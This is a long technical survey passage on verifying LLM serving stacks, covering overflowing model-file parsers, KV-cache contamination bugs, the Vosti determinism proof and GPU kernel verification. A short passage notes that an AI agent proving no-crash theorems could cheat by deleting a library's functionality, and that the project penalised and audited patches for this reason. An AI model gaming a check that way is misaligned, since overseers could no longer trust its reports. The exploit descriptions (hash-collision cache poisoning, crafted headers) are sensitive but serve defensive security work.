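An attacker can publish a file whose header declares a tensor of 2^32 by 2^32 two-byte elements, with both positions set to 0. In the loop, n starts at 2 and becomes 2^33 after the first dimension. After the second it should be 2^65, but the processor stores 0. The declared range is also 0 bytes long, so the check passes. The engine then treats an empty piece of data as a matrix with four billion rows. If it reads the first element of the second row, it accesses memory 8 gibibytes past the start of the tensor.

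Rejecting a total of zero would not fix the check. A shape of 3 by 6,148,914,691,236,517,206 has 2^64 + 2 elements, so with two-byte elements n wraps to 4, and a four-byte range would pass.

Verus rejects this function. At the line "n = n * d", it requires a proof that the result fits in 64 bits, and nothing limits d, which is read from the file. The programmer has to add a test that multiplies only if d is 0 or n is at most (2^64 − 1) / d, and rejects the file otherwise. Whenever the loop continues, the processor's multiplication then gives the same answer as the mathematical one, so the invariant holds. At the end n is the tensor's true size, so the final comparison establishes the "ensures" line. The official safetensors library, written in Rust, already uses a multiplication that reports overflow. A parser in pure Python would not have the bug either, because Python's integers do not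 wrap.

A loader can make the same mistake with N, the number stored in the file's first eight bytes, if it checks that 8 + N is no greater than the file's length. If N is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps to 7 and the check passes. Once the loader has confirmed that the file has at least eight bytes, it can safely compare N with the length minus 8.

The specification is still too weak, because a loader that rejected every file would satisfy it. It should also require the loader to accept every valid file, but the repaired check would fail that requirement. A tensor of 2^32 by 2^32 by 0 elements is valid but empty, and the check rejects it because the product overflows before the loop reaches the zero. The engineer must either change the code or write an exception into the specification. The specification also lets two tensors share bytes, which the format forbids. No property of the header can show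 that the data contains the values the model's developer trained.

### Generating a parser from a description of the format

Most of the reasoning about bounds and overflow is the same from one binary format to the next. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, uses this to generate a parser and its proof from an engineer's description of the format. According to slides from a meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, the code generator should be proved correct once so that its users need no proof effort.

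The description looks much like a C data structure. In an example from Project Everest, the research project behind the tool, a point has two 16-bit numbers, x and y, and the engineer writes little more than those two fields and their types. According to Microsoft's *EverParse*, the tool first generates code and proofs in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. After F* checks the proofs, it produces C code that existing software can call.

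Swamy and colleagues (2022), in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers*, guarantee that the C code is memory-safe, that its arithmetic cannot overflow, and that it is functionally correct, meaning that it accepts exactly the messages that fit the description. The code also never performs a double fetch, the mistake of reading the same value from shared memory twice. For example, a program might read a length of 100, approve it, and read the length again just before copying the data. If an attacker changes the value to 100,000 in between, the program copies 100,000 bytes. Hypervisors are exposed to this because they exchange data with virtual machines through memory that a hostile tenant can rewrite at any moment. A loader that maps a weight file into memory has a similar problem if anyone else can write to the file.

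An earlier version, described in *EverParse: Verified Secure Zero-Copy Parsers for Authenticated Message Formats* (2019), also guarantees that each message has only one binary form. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to change the bytes of a signed message without changing its meaning. The current documentation, Project Everest's *3d*, excludes secret-independence from its guarantees, so the time a parser takes may reveal something about the data. That could matter for a user's prompt, though it hardly matters for a public model file.

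EverParse has been in production for years. Swamy and colleagues describe nearly 100 formats, mostly in the networking code of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. By 2025, according to slides from LangSec, a workshop on parser security, EverParse code validated every network packet passing through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and the Azure cloud. EverParse had generated 30,000 lines of C from about 6,000 lines of format descriptions. A request to a model hosted on Azure therefore goes through verified parsers before it reaches any inference engine.

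The tool suits binary formats with fixed fields and explicit lengths. A LangSec abstract lists uses in TLS and QUIC, which encrypt web traffic, and in X.509, the format of the certificates that identify web servers. GGUF headers look like a good fit. Compressed images fit less well because a description of the fields does not cover decompression, so someone also has to verify the decoder's algorithm. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports this kind of work on parts of the decoder in liblzma, a widely used compression library. AI agents proved 22 theorems in Rocq, while people kept control of the specifications.

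### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Most parsers in a serving stack already exist, and few maintainers will rewrite them from format descriptions or write specifications by hand. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a method that requires neither. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

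The method starts from fuzz tests that the libraries' developers had already written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short function that passes an array of bytes to the library. For a JSON parser, it might be:

```
fuzz_test(data, length):
    tree = parse(data, length)
    if tree is not null:
        free(tree)
    return 0
```

Instead of running this function on sample inputs, the project used it to state a theorem:

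```
for every input shorter than 64 MB,
and every response the modelled Linux system can give:
    the program exits normally
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu et al., 2026), which criticises the project, describes how it works. A compiler first combines the library and the test into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks called sanitisers, which crash the program when it makes an invalid memory access or performs an operation that the C language leaves undefined. Without them, a program could read past the end of an array and still exit normally. A tool then generates the theorem from the program and formal models of RISC-V and a Linux process, with no part written by hand. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines, and Rocq checks it.

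If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new theorem for the patched program. An agent could cheat by removing the library's functionality, since code that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

A proof about compiled code holds even if the compiler has bugs. It also avoids a problem with C, whose standard doesn't define what happens after an out-of-bounds write, whereas every machine instruction has a definite effect. Developers also don't have to rewrite their software in a language designed for verification, as OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out. RISC-V has a much simpler instruction set than the x86 processors in most servers,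 which simplifies both the formal model and the proofs.

Claude proved the theorem for 239 fuzz tests, or entry points, in the 123 libraries. It also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parser. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no code changes, along with the specifications of those it could not prove. Lim and colleagues count 32 libraries with public proofs.

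Exiting normally is a weak property for a parser, because the output may still be wrong. Some fuzz tests also check the output, for example by confirming that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, and a proof that such a test never fails establishes that property too. OpenNET describes two cases in which the project proved more than this. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of the language. That description could be wrong, so the project compared the interpreter with the standard Python implementation on 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed on 99.95 percent, and the differences were known edge cases.

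The machine model also covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs with a fixed amount of memory, whereas an inference engine runs many threads and loads its libraries separately at startup. Production servers also normally run without sanitisers. If the version with sanitisers never fails a check, the same source code should be safe without them, but that conclusion again relies on the compiler. For a server operator, the theorem is strong evidence about a library's source code, but it doesn't prove that the program running on the server is safe.

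### What one fuzz test leaves out

Lim and colleagues mainly object that a fuzz test usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and the proof covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream, reads from it any number of times and closes it. The read function should never copy more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the requested length with the total size of the stream.

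The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read, the number of bytes remaining equals the total, so the mistake has no effect and the no-crash theorem is true. But if a program reads 40 bytes at a time from a 64-byte stream, only 24 bytes remain after the first read. The second request for 40 is below the total of 64, so the function copies all 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end.

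Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with public proofs to see how much the real fuzz tests omit. On average, the tests call 22.1 percent of a library's functions. The researchers then used AI agents to write "verification harnesses", which call 89.3 percent on average. Each harness treats its input bytes as instructions for what to call next and skips any call that the library's rules forbid, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof about the harness therefore covers every legal order of the calls it can make. The table shows the libraries whose work is closest to that of a serving stack.

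| Library | What it handles | Functions called by the fuzz test | Functions called by the verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | JSON | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| json-c | JSON | 31.5% | 78.5% |
| simdjson | JSON | 13.1% | 90.3% |
| Boost.JSON | JSON | 5.1% | 63.3% |
| Boost.Beast | HTTP | 2.6% | 62.3% |
| zlib | Compressed data | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Leptonica | Images | 10.2% | 97.5% |

These percentages probably overstate the problem for any particular server. An attacker can reach only the functions that the server calls, and a server that parses JSON may use only a few of them. But the server may call them in a different order from the fuzz test, so a test that covers all of them could still miss the server's sequence of calls. An operator could write a harness that makes the same calls as the server, with the same options, and try to verify that. This would be less work than verifying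 every legal use of the library.

Nobody has yet proved the new harnesses crash-free. They are harder to verify than fuzz tests because the library's state carries over from one call to the next, so the prover has to find an invariant that every call preserves. In the invented library, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the size of the stream, and the faulty read function breaks it. Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as a challenge to other researchers, and report that ordinary fuzzing with the harnesses has already found new bugs.

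### From RISC-V to ordinary servers

Most servers run x86 processors and use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas Anthropic and Theorem's programs used musl, a simpler library. Eight days after Anthropic and Theorem's announcement, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 released a Lean proof about an x86 program that uses glibc. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof to cover such a program from start to exit.

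Much of the difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own code. A plain C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as one on RISC-V with musl. Glibc also picks different versions of common functions for different processors. On the processor Zellic used, glibc's string comparison function has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl's RISC-V version.

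The theorem states that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing. The proof assumes a particular model of processor and that every memory request to the operating system succeeds. On a server with a different processor, glibc might select other versions of its functions, which the proof would not cover. Zellic's model, like the RISC-V model, covers only single-threaded programs that contain their own libraries. Leip calls the release a research preview, and it is far from covering 239 entry points.

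In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the Arm machine code of libsignal, the software behind the Signal messenger's encryption. Some cloud servers also use Arm processors. The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include authentication and the secrecy of past messages after an attacker steals a key. No tool could derive them from a fuzz test, so people worked with an AI agent to write the specifications. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions.

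## Scheduling, batching and the shared cache

The scheduler and the KV cache serve many requests at once, and some of their failures appear only when particular requests overlap. Parser failures are easier to reproduce, usually from a single file, because a parser handles one input at a time. Scheduler and cache failures can also be silent, since a request that reads the wrong cache block still gets numbers of the right type, and the model produces a fluent reply from them.

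### What fuzzing found

GRIEF, Zhao and colleagues' fuzzer, takes as input a timed trace, which is a list of client actions, such as sending or cancelling a request, with a time for each. Every request in the trace is valid on its own. The fuzzer shifts the times, adds or removes actions, and splices traces together, for example so that one fills the cache just before another puts the server under load. A label on each request fixes the text of its prompt, so GRIEF can change the timing while keeping the prompt the same, and if the reply then changes, the cause is in the server.

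A reply can also change without a bug. GPUs round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and many GPU kernels change the order when the batch size changes. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can swap their ranking. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace and examines the first token that differs. It dismisses the case if the two candidates were nearly tied and reports it if their scores were far apart.

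Zhao and colleagues used a small model with half a billion weights for their eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, but the counts in their table of failure types add up to 13. The confirmed cases do add up to the 10 they report. According to the University of Maryland's July 2026 announcement, *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, the total has since risen to 16, and four of the flaws have CVE numbers.

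In one of the slowdowns, an attack by a single client left eight others with almost no service. Zhao and colleagues report that the wait for a first token grew by a factor of 1,361, although the two medians they give differ by a factor of about 1,550. The attacking request added work for the server's main processor at every step, and the operating system kept suspending the one loop that drives the GPU for all clients. The GPU sat idle during these pauses, so the other clients were not simply queueing behind a long job. Once the attack stopped, the median wait returned to its normal level of about 12 milliseconds.

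### A disputed case of contamination

The arithmetic problem whose answer changed from 87 to 63 is one of Zhao and colleagues' main examples of one request contaminating another. They link this failure to CVE-2026-7141. In *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, Zyz3366 (2026), who reported that flaw, claims that vLLM reuses freed cache blocks without clearing them, so one user's conversation could influence another user's reply or appear in it word for word. The University of Maryland also states that private prompts appeared in other users' sessions.

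Zhao and colleagues' own experiment does not support a leak of text in this case. The wrong reply was the same whatever the attacking prompt said, but it should have changed with the prompt if the victim's request had been reading what remained of it.

The vulnerability database GCVE (2026), in a record last updated in August, lists the flaw as disputed and notes that the proposed patch did not fix it. It quotes an unnamed third party who suggests a harmless explanation, which is that batches of different shapes use different GPU kernels, and these round differently. OSV's copy of the record, *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), updated in late October, still marks the flaw as disputed and rates its severity as low.

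Rounding would explain why the attacker's text made no difference, since only the shape of the batch would matter. It also fits the published transcripts, in which the correct and incorrect replies first differ over a synonym ("times" or "multiplied by") and the wrong total comes later. But the answer stayed at 87 when the victim's request ran alongside an ordinary one, and GRIEF's replay check is meant to screen out near-ties. The published evidence doesn't establish whether rounding was the cause. Either way, the victim got a wrong answer because of someone else's request, and a proof of determinism has to rule out both causes.

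### Memory errors that stay in bounds

Other cache bugs have well-understood causes. In *KVGuard*, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 29 of these bugs from the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang and found eight new ones. These engines reserve one large region of GPU memory at start-up and hand out blocks from it. When a request reads another customer's block, the read is still inside that region, so the usual tools for catching memory errors miss it.

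In one vLLM bug, two requests shared a block containing the words "It is". The scheduler moved one request's write position back by two tokens, and the request wrote the values for "job" over those for "is". The other request then read "job", as would any later request with the same opening. In an SGLang bug, the engine freed a block that the prefix cache still listed as reusable. A second request overwrote the block, and a third request that matched the old prefix read the second request's values. In another vLLM bug, the engine moved blocks to ordinary memory to save space. While bringing them back, it marked one as ready without loading its contents, so the model read whatever was there before.

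KVGuard is a run-time checker that records which requests may read or write each block and which entries the engine has filled. It detects all 29 bugs. With one mid-sized model, each token took 3.0 percent longer on vLLM and 7.4 percent longer on SGLang. Cheong and colleagues intend it for testing during development. Like any run-time checker, it covers only the executions that someone has run.

### Determinism, defined through views

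Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine with a proof of determinism that covers all executions. The theorem compares two executions of the server, each with its own mix of other requests.

At each step, the engine produces an output record for some of the requests. A record contains the logits and the token that the sampler picked. A request's "view" is the list of its own records in order. The view leaves out everything else, including other requests' records, the request's identifier, its place in the batch, and any steps in which it produced nothing. The definition is then:

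```
for all executions T1 and T2 with the same configuration W,
and all requests r1 in T1 and r2 in T2:
    if    prompt(r1) = prompt(r2)  and  sampler(r1) = sampler(r2)
    then  one of view(r1, T1) and view(r2, T2)
          is the beginning of the other
```

The configuration W includes the weights, the number formats, and everything else about the hardware and software that affects the values. The sampler's state includes its random seed. Either execution may start with other requests already running and any cache contents the engine could have accumulated.

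Suppose a request gets tokens at steps 1, 2 and 3 of one execution. In another execution, a long document delays it, and it gets tokens only at steps 4 and 9 before the record ends. Its view has three entries in the first execution and two in the second. Determinism requires the second view to match the first two entries of the first view, bit for bit in every logit. The lengths may differ because the definition covers finite executions, which can stop at any point.

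### The cache invariant

To prove this, Qin and colleagues compare every stored cache entry with a reference value, f_KV(W, tokens, p). This is the key and value vectors, at every layer, that the engine would compute for position p if it processed the tokens from the beginning with an empty cache. Later tokens cannot change these vectors, so the same reference value is correct for every request that begins with the same tokens. The invariant is:

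```
for every running request and every reusable prefix,
and every position p stored for it:
    stored value at p  =  f_KV(W, tokens of that prefix, p)
```

The equality must still hold after the request that computed the values has finished. It doesn't apply to memory that the engine has not yet filled, which no request may read. An engine that marks a block as ready without loading it, as vLLM did, breaks the invariant because it counts a position as stored without establishing the equality.

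An example with two requests shows how the engine maintains the invariant. Vosti calls its cache blocks pages, and in this example a page holds two tokens. Request A arrives first, with the prompt "the cat sat down". The cache is empty, so the engine computes all four positions. It stores "the cat" in page 7 and "sat down" in page 2, and records page 7 as the parent of page 2.

Request B arrives a step later with "the cat ran off". Vosti finds page 7 and checks that it contains exactly the tokens "the cat" and belongs at the start of a prompt. B can then use page 7, and the engine computes only "ran off", which it stores in page 9:

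```
page 7: "the cat"
   |-- page 2: "sat down"     request A
   |-- page 9: "ran off"      request B
```

If both requests had arrived in the same step, B could not have used page 7. Vosti looks for matches before it registers the pages that the current step will fill, so no request can reuse a page whose values don't exist yet.

Page 7 can no longer change. The engine writes new values only to private pages, and the proof requires that no two writes in a step overlap and that none overwrites a stored prefix. In the "job" bug, the scheduler chose a write position inside a shared block. Verus would reject a scheduler that could do this, because the programmer could not prove that the write position was private.

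Now suppose that both requests finish and memory runs short. The engine may evict page 2, which no request is using and which has no children. It may not evict page 7 while page 9 is still in the cache. If it did, and then stored "a dog" in page 7, the record for page 9 would still describe it as "ran off", following page 7. A request for "a dog ran off" would match both pages, but the values in page 9 were computed from text in which a cat ran off. The engine prevents this by evicting only leaves, which are pages without children.

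Finally, request C arrives with "the cat sat still". C can use page 7, and the engine recomputes "sat" along with "still" in a new page. The new values for "sat" are bit-for-bit the same as those the engine discarded with page 2, so C's reply doesn't depend on whether the eviction happened.

### Induction over engine steps

The main theorem concerns a single engine step. If the invariant holds before the step, it holds afterwards, and the logits for each request that produces a token equal those from a computation on its full history with an empty cache. At start-up there are no stored values, so the invariant holds trivially. A new request also begins with nothing stored. When the engine attaches reused pages to it, the proof follows three equalities for each reused position p:

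```
value the new request reads at p
    = value stored in the reused page         its page table points there
    = f_KV(W, tokens of the page's prefix, p) the invariant before the step
    = f_KV(W, the new request's tokens, p)    the tokens match exactly
```

The engine then runs the model. The Verus proof treats each GPU operation as an unknown function and assumes that it gives a request the same result in any batch. A second tool proves this assumption for the GPU kernels. The new values therefore match their reference values too. Since the writes are private, they don't change other requests' values, and eviction only removes entries.

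Because of this assumption, an engine proof alone would not have ruled out CVE-2026-73558, the GPU kernel index overflow that OSV describes as a data leak between users. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.27.0.

A second induction extends the result from one token to a whole reply. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state start with the same history, so their first logits are equal. The sampler's choice depends only on the logits and its state, so both requests get the same token and the same next sampler state. Appending that token keeps their histories equal. Steps in which a request produces no token don't affect its history, so the two requests produce the same sequence of tokens for as long as both continue.

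### How a hash collision breaks the argument

vLLM identifies reusable blocks by their hashes, and a hash collision occurs when different tokens give the same hash. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is not designed to resist attack. Python 3.12 also made one of the function's results, the hash of the empty value None, a predictable constant. This made it easier for an attacker to construct a collision in advance.

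Suppose a company begins all its requests with the same instructions, and an attacker knows them. The attacker searches for a different block of tokens with the same hash and sends it before the company's block is in the cache. The engine stores the values it computes from the attacker's block under that hash. When the company sends a request, the engine finds a match, skips the computation, and continues from the attacker's text as if the company had written it.

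Accidental collisions are too rare to matter in practice. With a well-mixed 64-bit hash and 500,000 blocks in the cache, the chance that any two collide is about one in 150 million. In a deliberate collision, the attacker's request could also read the victim's stored values, but the attacker would already need to know the victim's tokens to find the collision. This may be why MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) records no impact on confidentiality and gives a severity score of 2.6 out of 10. vLLM addressed the flaw in version 0.7.2.

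A collision would break the last of the three equalities in Vosti's proof, which depends on this line:

```
history[0:c] = q.tokens
```

Here c is the number of reused positions, "history" is the new request's tokens, and q is the stored prefix. Vosti also uses hashes, but only to find candidates. It then compares the tokens themselves, the page's depth in the prompt and its parent page. If a programmer removed the comparison, Verus could no longer prove the line and would reject the code.

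The programmer could make the proof succeed again by assuming that different blocks never have the same hash. This assumption is reasonable for a strong cryptographic hash, but it was false for Python's hash, and the proof would still have succeeded. A reader would have to check the list of assumptions to find out whether a verified cache had this flaw.

### What determinism gives a customer

Determinism implies noninterference for output values. If customer A's prompt and sampler state are the same in two executions, A's tokens and logits are the same, whatever customer B sends. B therefore cannot alter the values in A's reply, and nothing from B's prompt can leak into them. The theorem does not distinguish between customers, so the same guarantee holds between requests from a single customer.

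A proof that the engine is deterministic also helps operators investigate incidents. An operator who receives a complaint about a strange reply can rerun the request on an idle server with the same configuration, and the engine will give the same reply. If it doesn't, something outside the proof has failed, such as the hardware or an assumption.

The definition lets one view be shorter than the other, so B may still affect how much of the reply A receives. It also doesn't cover timing, so a customer may learn something from how quickly a reply arrives. It doesn't require correct answers either. Like the engine that returns only zeros, an engine that answered every prompt by printing its own weights would satisfy the definition, because the weights are part of the fixed configuration.

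The results below come from applying the theorem to the failures in Zhao and colleagues' table. They describe what the same failures would mean in Vosti, since vLLM and SGLang have no such proof.

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed | Would Vosti's proof exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 | Yes, if the output values change, whether because of stale cache entries or rounding |
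| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | No |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | No |

The crash that GRIEF found in SGLang shows how engineers could extend the proof. The scheduler's list of active adapters no longer matched the set the server had loaded, and the scheduler built a batch that exceeded the adapter limit, so a run-time check stopped the server. The proof could add the invariant that every adapter in a batch is loaded and that the number of adapters in the batch is within the limit. This is a property of a single run, and Verus could check it as it checks Vosti's other invariants. Determinism does not require it, because a crashed server gives no wrong output.

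The slowdown is harder to rule out. Engineers could prove that the scheduler is fair, meaning it never passes over a waiting request more than a fixed number of times. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, however, the operating system had suspended the loop that runs the scheduler, so a fair scheduler would have stalled too. A useful proof would have to show that one request can add only a limited amount of processor work to a step, and assume that the operating system gives the loop enough time to run. Cache bugs can also stop progress. One of the eight new bugs Cheong and colleagues found leaves requests waiting for admission.

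### Identical tokens under different configurations

Vosti's theorem holds for one fixed configuration, but a large service runs several at once. Its servers may have different adapters or, during an update, different versions of the weights. They may also share a store of KV cache entries, so one server can reuse what another has computed.

*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) examines three pieces of software that connect vLLM to shared KV caches. All three build an entry's key from its tokens and a few facts about the model, but leave out the adapter, the version of the weights and the customer's cache salt. Two requests with the same tokens but different adapters therefore get the same key, even without a hash collision. In one experiment with no attacker, reusing entries across adapters reduced the model's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64.

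In Vosti's proof, f_KV(W1, tokens, p) and f_KV(W2, tokens, p) can differ when the configurations W1 and W2 differ, so matching tokens are not enough to reuse a cache entry. Song and colleagues propose that two requests must get different keys if their configurations would produce different values or if they do not have permission to share. Putting the adapter's number in the key would not be enough, because two servers may number the same adapter differently and would then never share its entries. In vLLM, the scheduler that looks up an entry has information about which adapter the request uses, but the process that stores the entry may not.

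Their repair gives each adapter a name that is the same on every server and passes it to both processes. This changed successful lookup times by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the ordinary variation between runs. They tested the rule by changing one part of the configuration at a time and checking that the key changed whenever the values did. Nobody has yet proved the rule for a running engine, though it could become an invariant in a proof like Vosti's.

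Some engines let a client save a conversation and restore it later. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports tests in which one client restored another client's saved conversation in all 200 trials, although each had its own valid API key. The model then reproduced the victim's secret in 126 of them. A deterministic engine could still leak this way, because it would treat the restored conversation as part of the request's history and continue it correctly. Preventing the leak requires an authorisation invariant that only the client who saved a conversation can restore it.

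### Larger models and other architectures

Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts, a design that many of the largest models use. Its proof therefore does not yet apply to the systems whose weights attackers have the most reason to steal.

When several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each may compute part of a sum, and the order in which the engine adds the parts affects the rounding. A proof would have to fix that order and track which prefix each GPU's cache entries belong to. Qin and colleagues suggest starting with determinism for a fixed arrangement of GPUs, since getting the same bits from four GPUs as from eight imposes further constraints.

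A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its subnetworks, called experts. The engine regroups the tokens of all the requests in a batch by expert and later puts the results back in order, so the proof needs invariants stating that each token stays tied to its own request. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from one batch. If request B's tokens fill an expert that request A's token needs, A's output can change. Determinism cannot be proved for such a model unless its designers first make the routing independent of the batch.

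Recurrent-state models keep a running summary of the text instead of a separate entry for each token, so the cache invariant would have to tie each stored summary to the exact tokens that produced it. These models also use one formula to process a long prompt in chunks and another to generate one token at a time. The formulas are mathematically equivalent but may round differently, so a proof of bitwise equality would need new algorithms or a more careful choice of operations.

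Engines also keep gaining features that affect the cache. Nine of the 29 older bugs in Cheong and colleagues' list involve speculative decoding, in which a method that takes little compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Seven involve moving cache entries to storage outside the GPU and back. An engineer who adds such a feature to a verified engine has to prove that it preserves the cache invariant, including when requests are cancelled halfway through.

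## GPU kernels and the arithmetic they perform

Vosti's engine proof relies on a second proof that each GPU kernel gives a request the same result in any batch. Operators also need kernels to stay within their memory and compute the right function, and researchers have built different tools to check these properties.

### How a GPU kernel goes wrong

A GPU kernel runs the same code in thousands of threads. The hardware groups threads into blocks, typically of 128 to 1,024, and splits each block into warps of 32. Threads in a block exchange data through a small shared memory and coordinate at barriers, which hold each thread until the others have arrived.

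Out-of-bounds accesses can go unnoticed. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes code in which 64 threads each read one element of a 48-element array. On all three generations of NVIDIA hardware tested, the last 16 threads read past the end, received zeros and kept running. NVIDIA's run-time checker, Compute Sanitizer, can miss such reads. The program ignored the extra values, so its results were correct, but future hardware might not tolerate the error.

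A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location with no barrier between them and at least one of them writes to it. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication that copies a piece of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the pieces, and then copies the next ones. If a programmer leaves out one barrier, a thread may overwrite a piece that another is still reading. On a given GPU the reading thread may always finish first, so the code can pass every test. A widely cited NVIDIA tutorial has races in its last three programs, which rely on the threads of a warp running in step, a behaviour NVIDIA later deprecated.

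A GPU kernel can also compute the wrong function, for example by omitting a step that clips extreme values. Optimised code usually rounds differently from the reference, so testers have to tolerate small differences, and the error from the omission may fall within that tolerance.

Finally, a result can depend on the size of the batch, because computers round after each addition. With 32-bit floating-point numbers:

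```
(10^8 + 1) - 10^8  =  0
(10^8 - 10^8) + 1  =  1
```

Single-precision floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so near 10^8 they are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10^8 therefore gives 10^8, and this kind of rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. A GPU kernel adds up thousands of products for each output and often splits the sum into parts that different threads compute. If the engine bases the number of parts on the batch size, other customers' requests can change the order of the additions. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on an SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

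### Memory and thread safety

Early verifiers concentrated on races. A race needs only two threads, so a tool can reason about one arbitrary pair and cover all the others. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUVerify, from 2012, reduces race checking to verifying an ordinary sequential program. GPUVerify also proves that no thread waits at a barrier that others never reach. It doesn't check whether the results are right, and by default it doesn't check array bounds. Several tools of this kind assume that every barrier stops a whole block. Tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplication hardware, synchronise only a warp, so these tools cannot analyse much of the code that runs today's models.

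*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) proves memory safety and freedom from races for programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. A language model writes annotations, and an existing verifier, VerCors, checks them. VerCors gives threads permissions to use memory. Writing to a location requires a permission of 1, reading requires any fraction above zero, and the permissions for one location cannot total more than 1. If thread 5 can write to C[5], no other thread can read or write it until a barrier redistributes the permissions. Operators don't have to trust the language model, but its annotations may include a "requires" line, such as that each block has exactly 256 threads, and the proof then covers only calls that meet that condition.

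ProofWright proved 74 of 100 generated GPU kernels safe, taking about three minutes each on average. In 17 of the other cases, the SMT solver was unstable, meaning that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to the program made it fail. In the remaining nine, the language model did not find the right annotations.

One of the paper's examples is code that passed repeated tests despite containing a race. Each thread handles four numbers, and threads from different blocks can race on any numbers left over at the end. In the code as printed, this happens only if a block has one or two threads, far fewer than usual. The code therefore can't be proved race-free for every launch size, although a server that always launches 256 threads per block would never hit the race.

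The same issue affects the results of KernelArmor, ProofWright's successor. KernelArmor proved 89 of the same 100 GPU kernels safe and supports many newer hardware features. On 740 more modern programs, it proved 84 safe, reported potential bugs in 582 and could not decide the other 74. Integer overflow was the main finding in 311 programs and misaligned memory access in 175. Many of these bugs occur only with unusual inputs. In one pooling program, a product overflows when a batch has 65,536 items and each item has 32,768 channels, because the result is 2^31, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

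An overflowing index let one vLLM user receive another's results in CVE-2026-73558, so such overflows can matter even if an operator might reasonably dismiss an input of that size. Many of these proofs would succeed if the "requires" line included a size limit. The engine would then have to enforce the limit, and a verifier could check that it does.

GPU code can be proved safe with little loss of speed. Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues had a coding agent optimise 11 operations, seven times each, and accepted a faster version only if the verifier KernelArmor had verified it. All 77 attempts ended with verified code, at 99 percent of the speed the agent reached without the verifier. When the agent worked without it, only 12 of the 77 final versions passed verification afterwards. The agent could usually repair a defect without slowing the code much, for instance by using 64-bit numbers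 for an index.

### Equivalence over the real numbers

A safe GPU kernel may still compute the wrong function. Driscoll and colleagues' tool, Volta, compares an optimised kernel with a simple reference version. It works on PTX, an assembly-like language that CUDA compiles to, and runs both programs with symbols such as x1 in place of numbers. Volta runs one thread until that thread reaches a barrier, then runs the next, and records which thread has used which memory location since the threads last synchronised. If it finds no race or deadlock in this order, every other order gives the same result. Driscoll and colleagues checked the key lemma behind this claim in a proof assistant.

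Volta then has two formulas for each output and must decide whether they are equal. Softmax, a function that attention uses to turn scores into weights, shows the difficulty. For two scores, the reference and the optimised code compute:

```
reference:   e^x1 / (e^x1 + e^x2)
optimised:   e^(x1-M) / (e^(x1-M) + e^(x2-M))      M = max(x1, x2)
```

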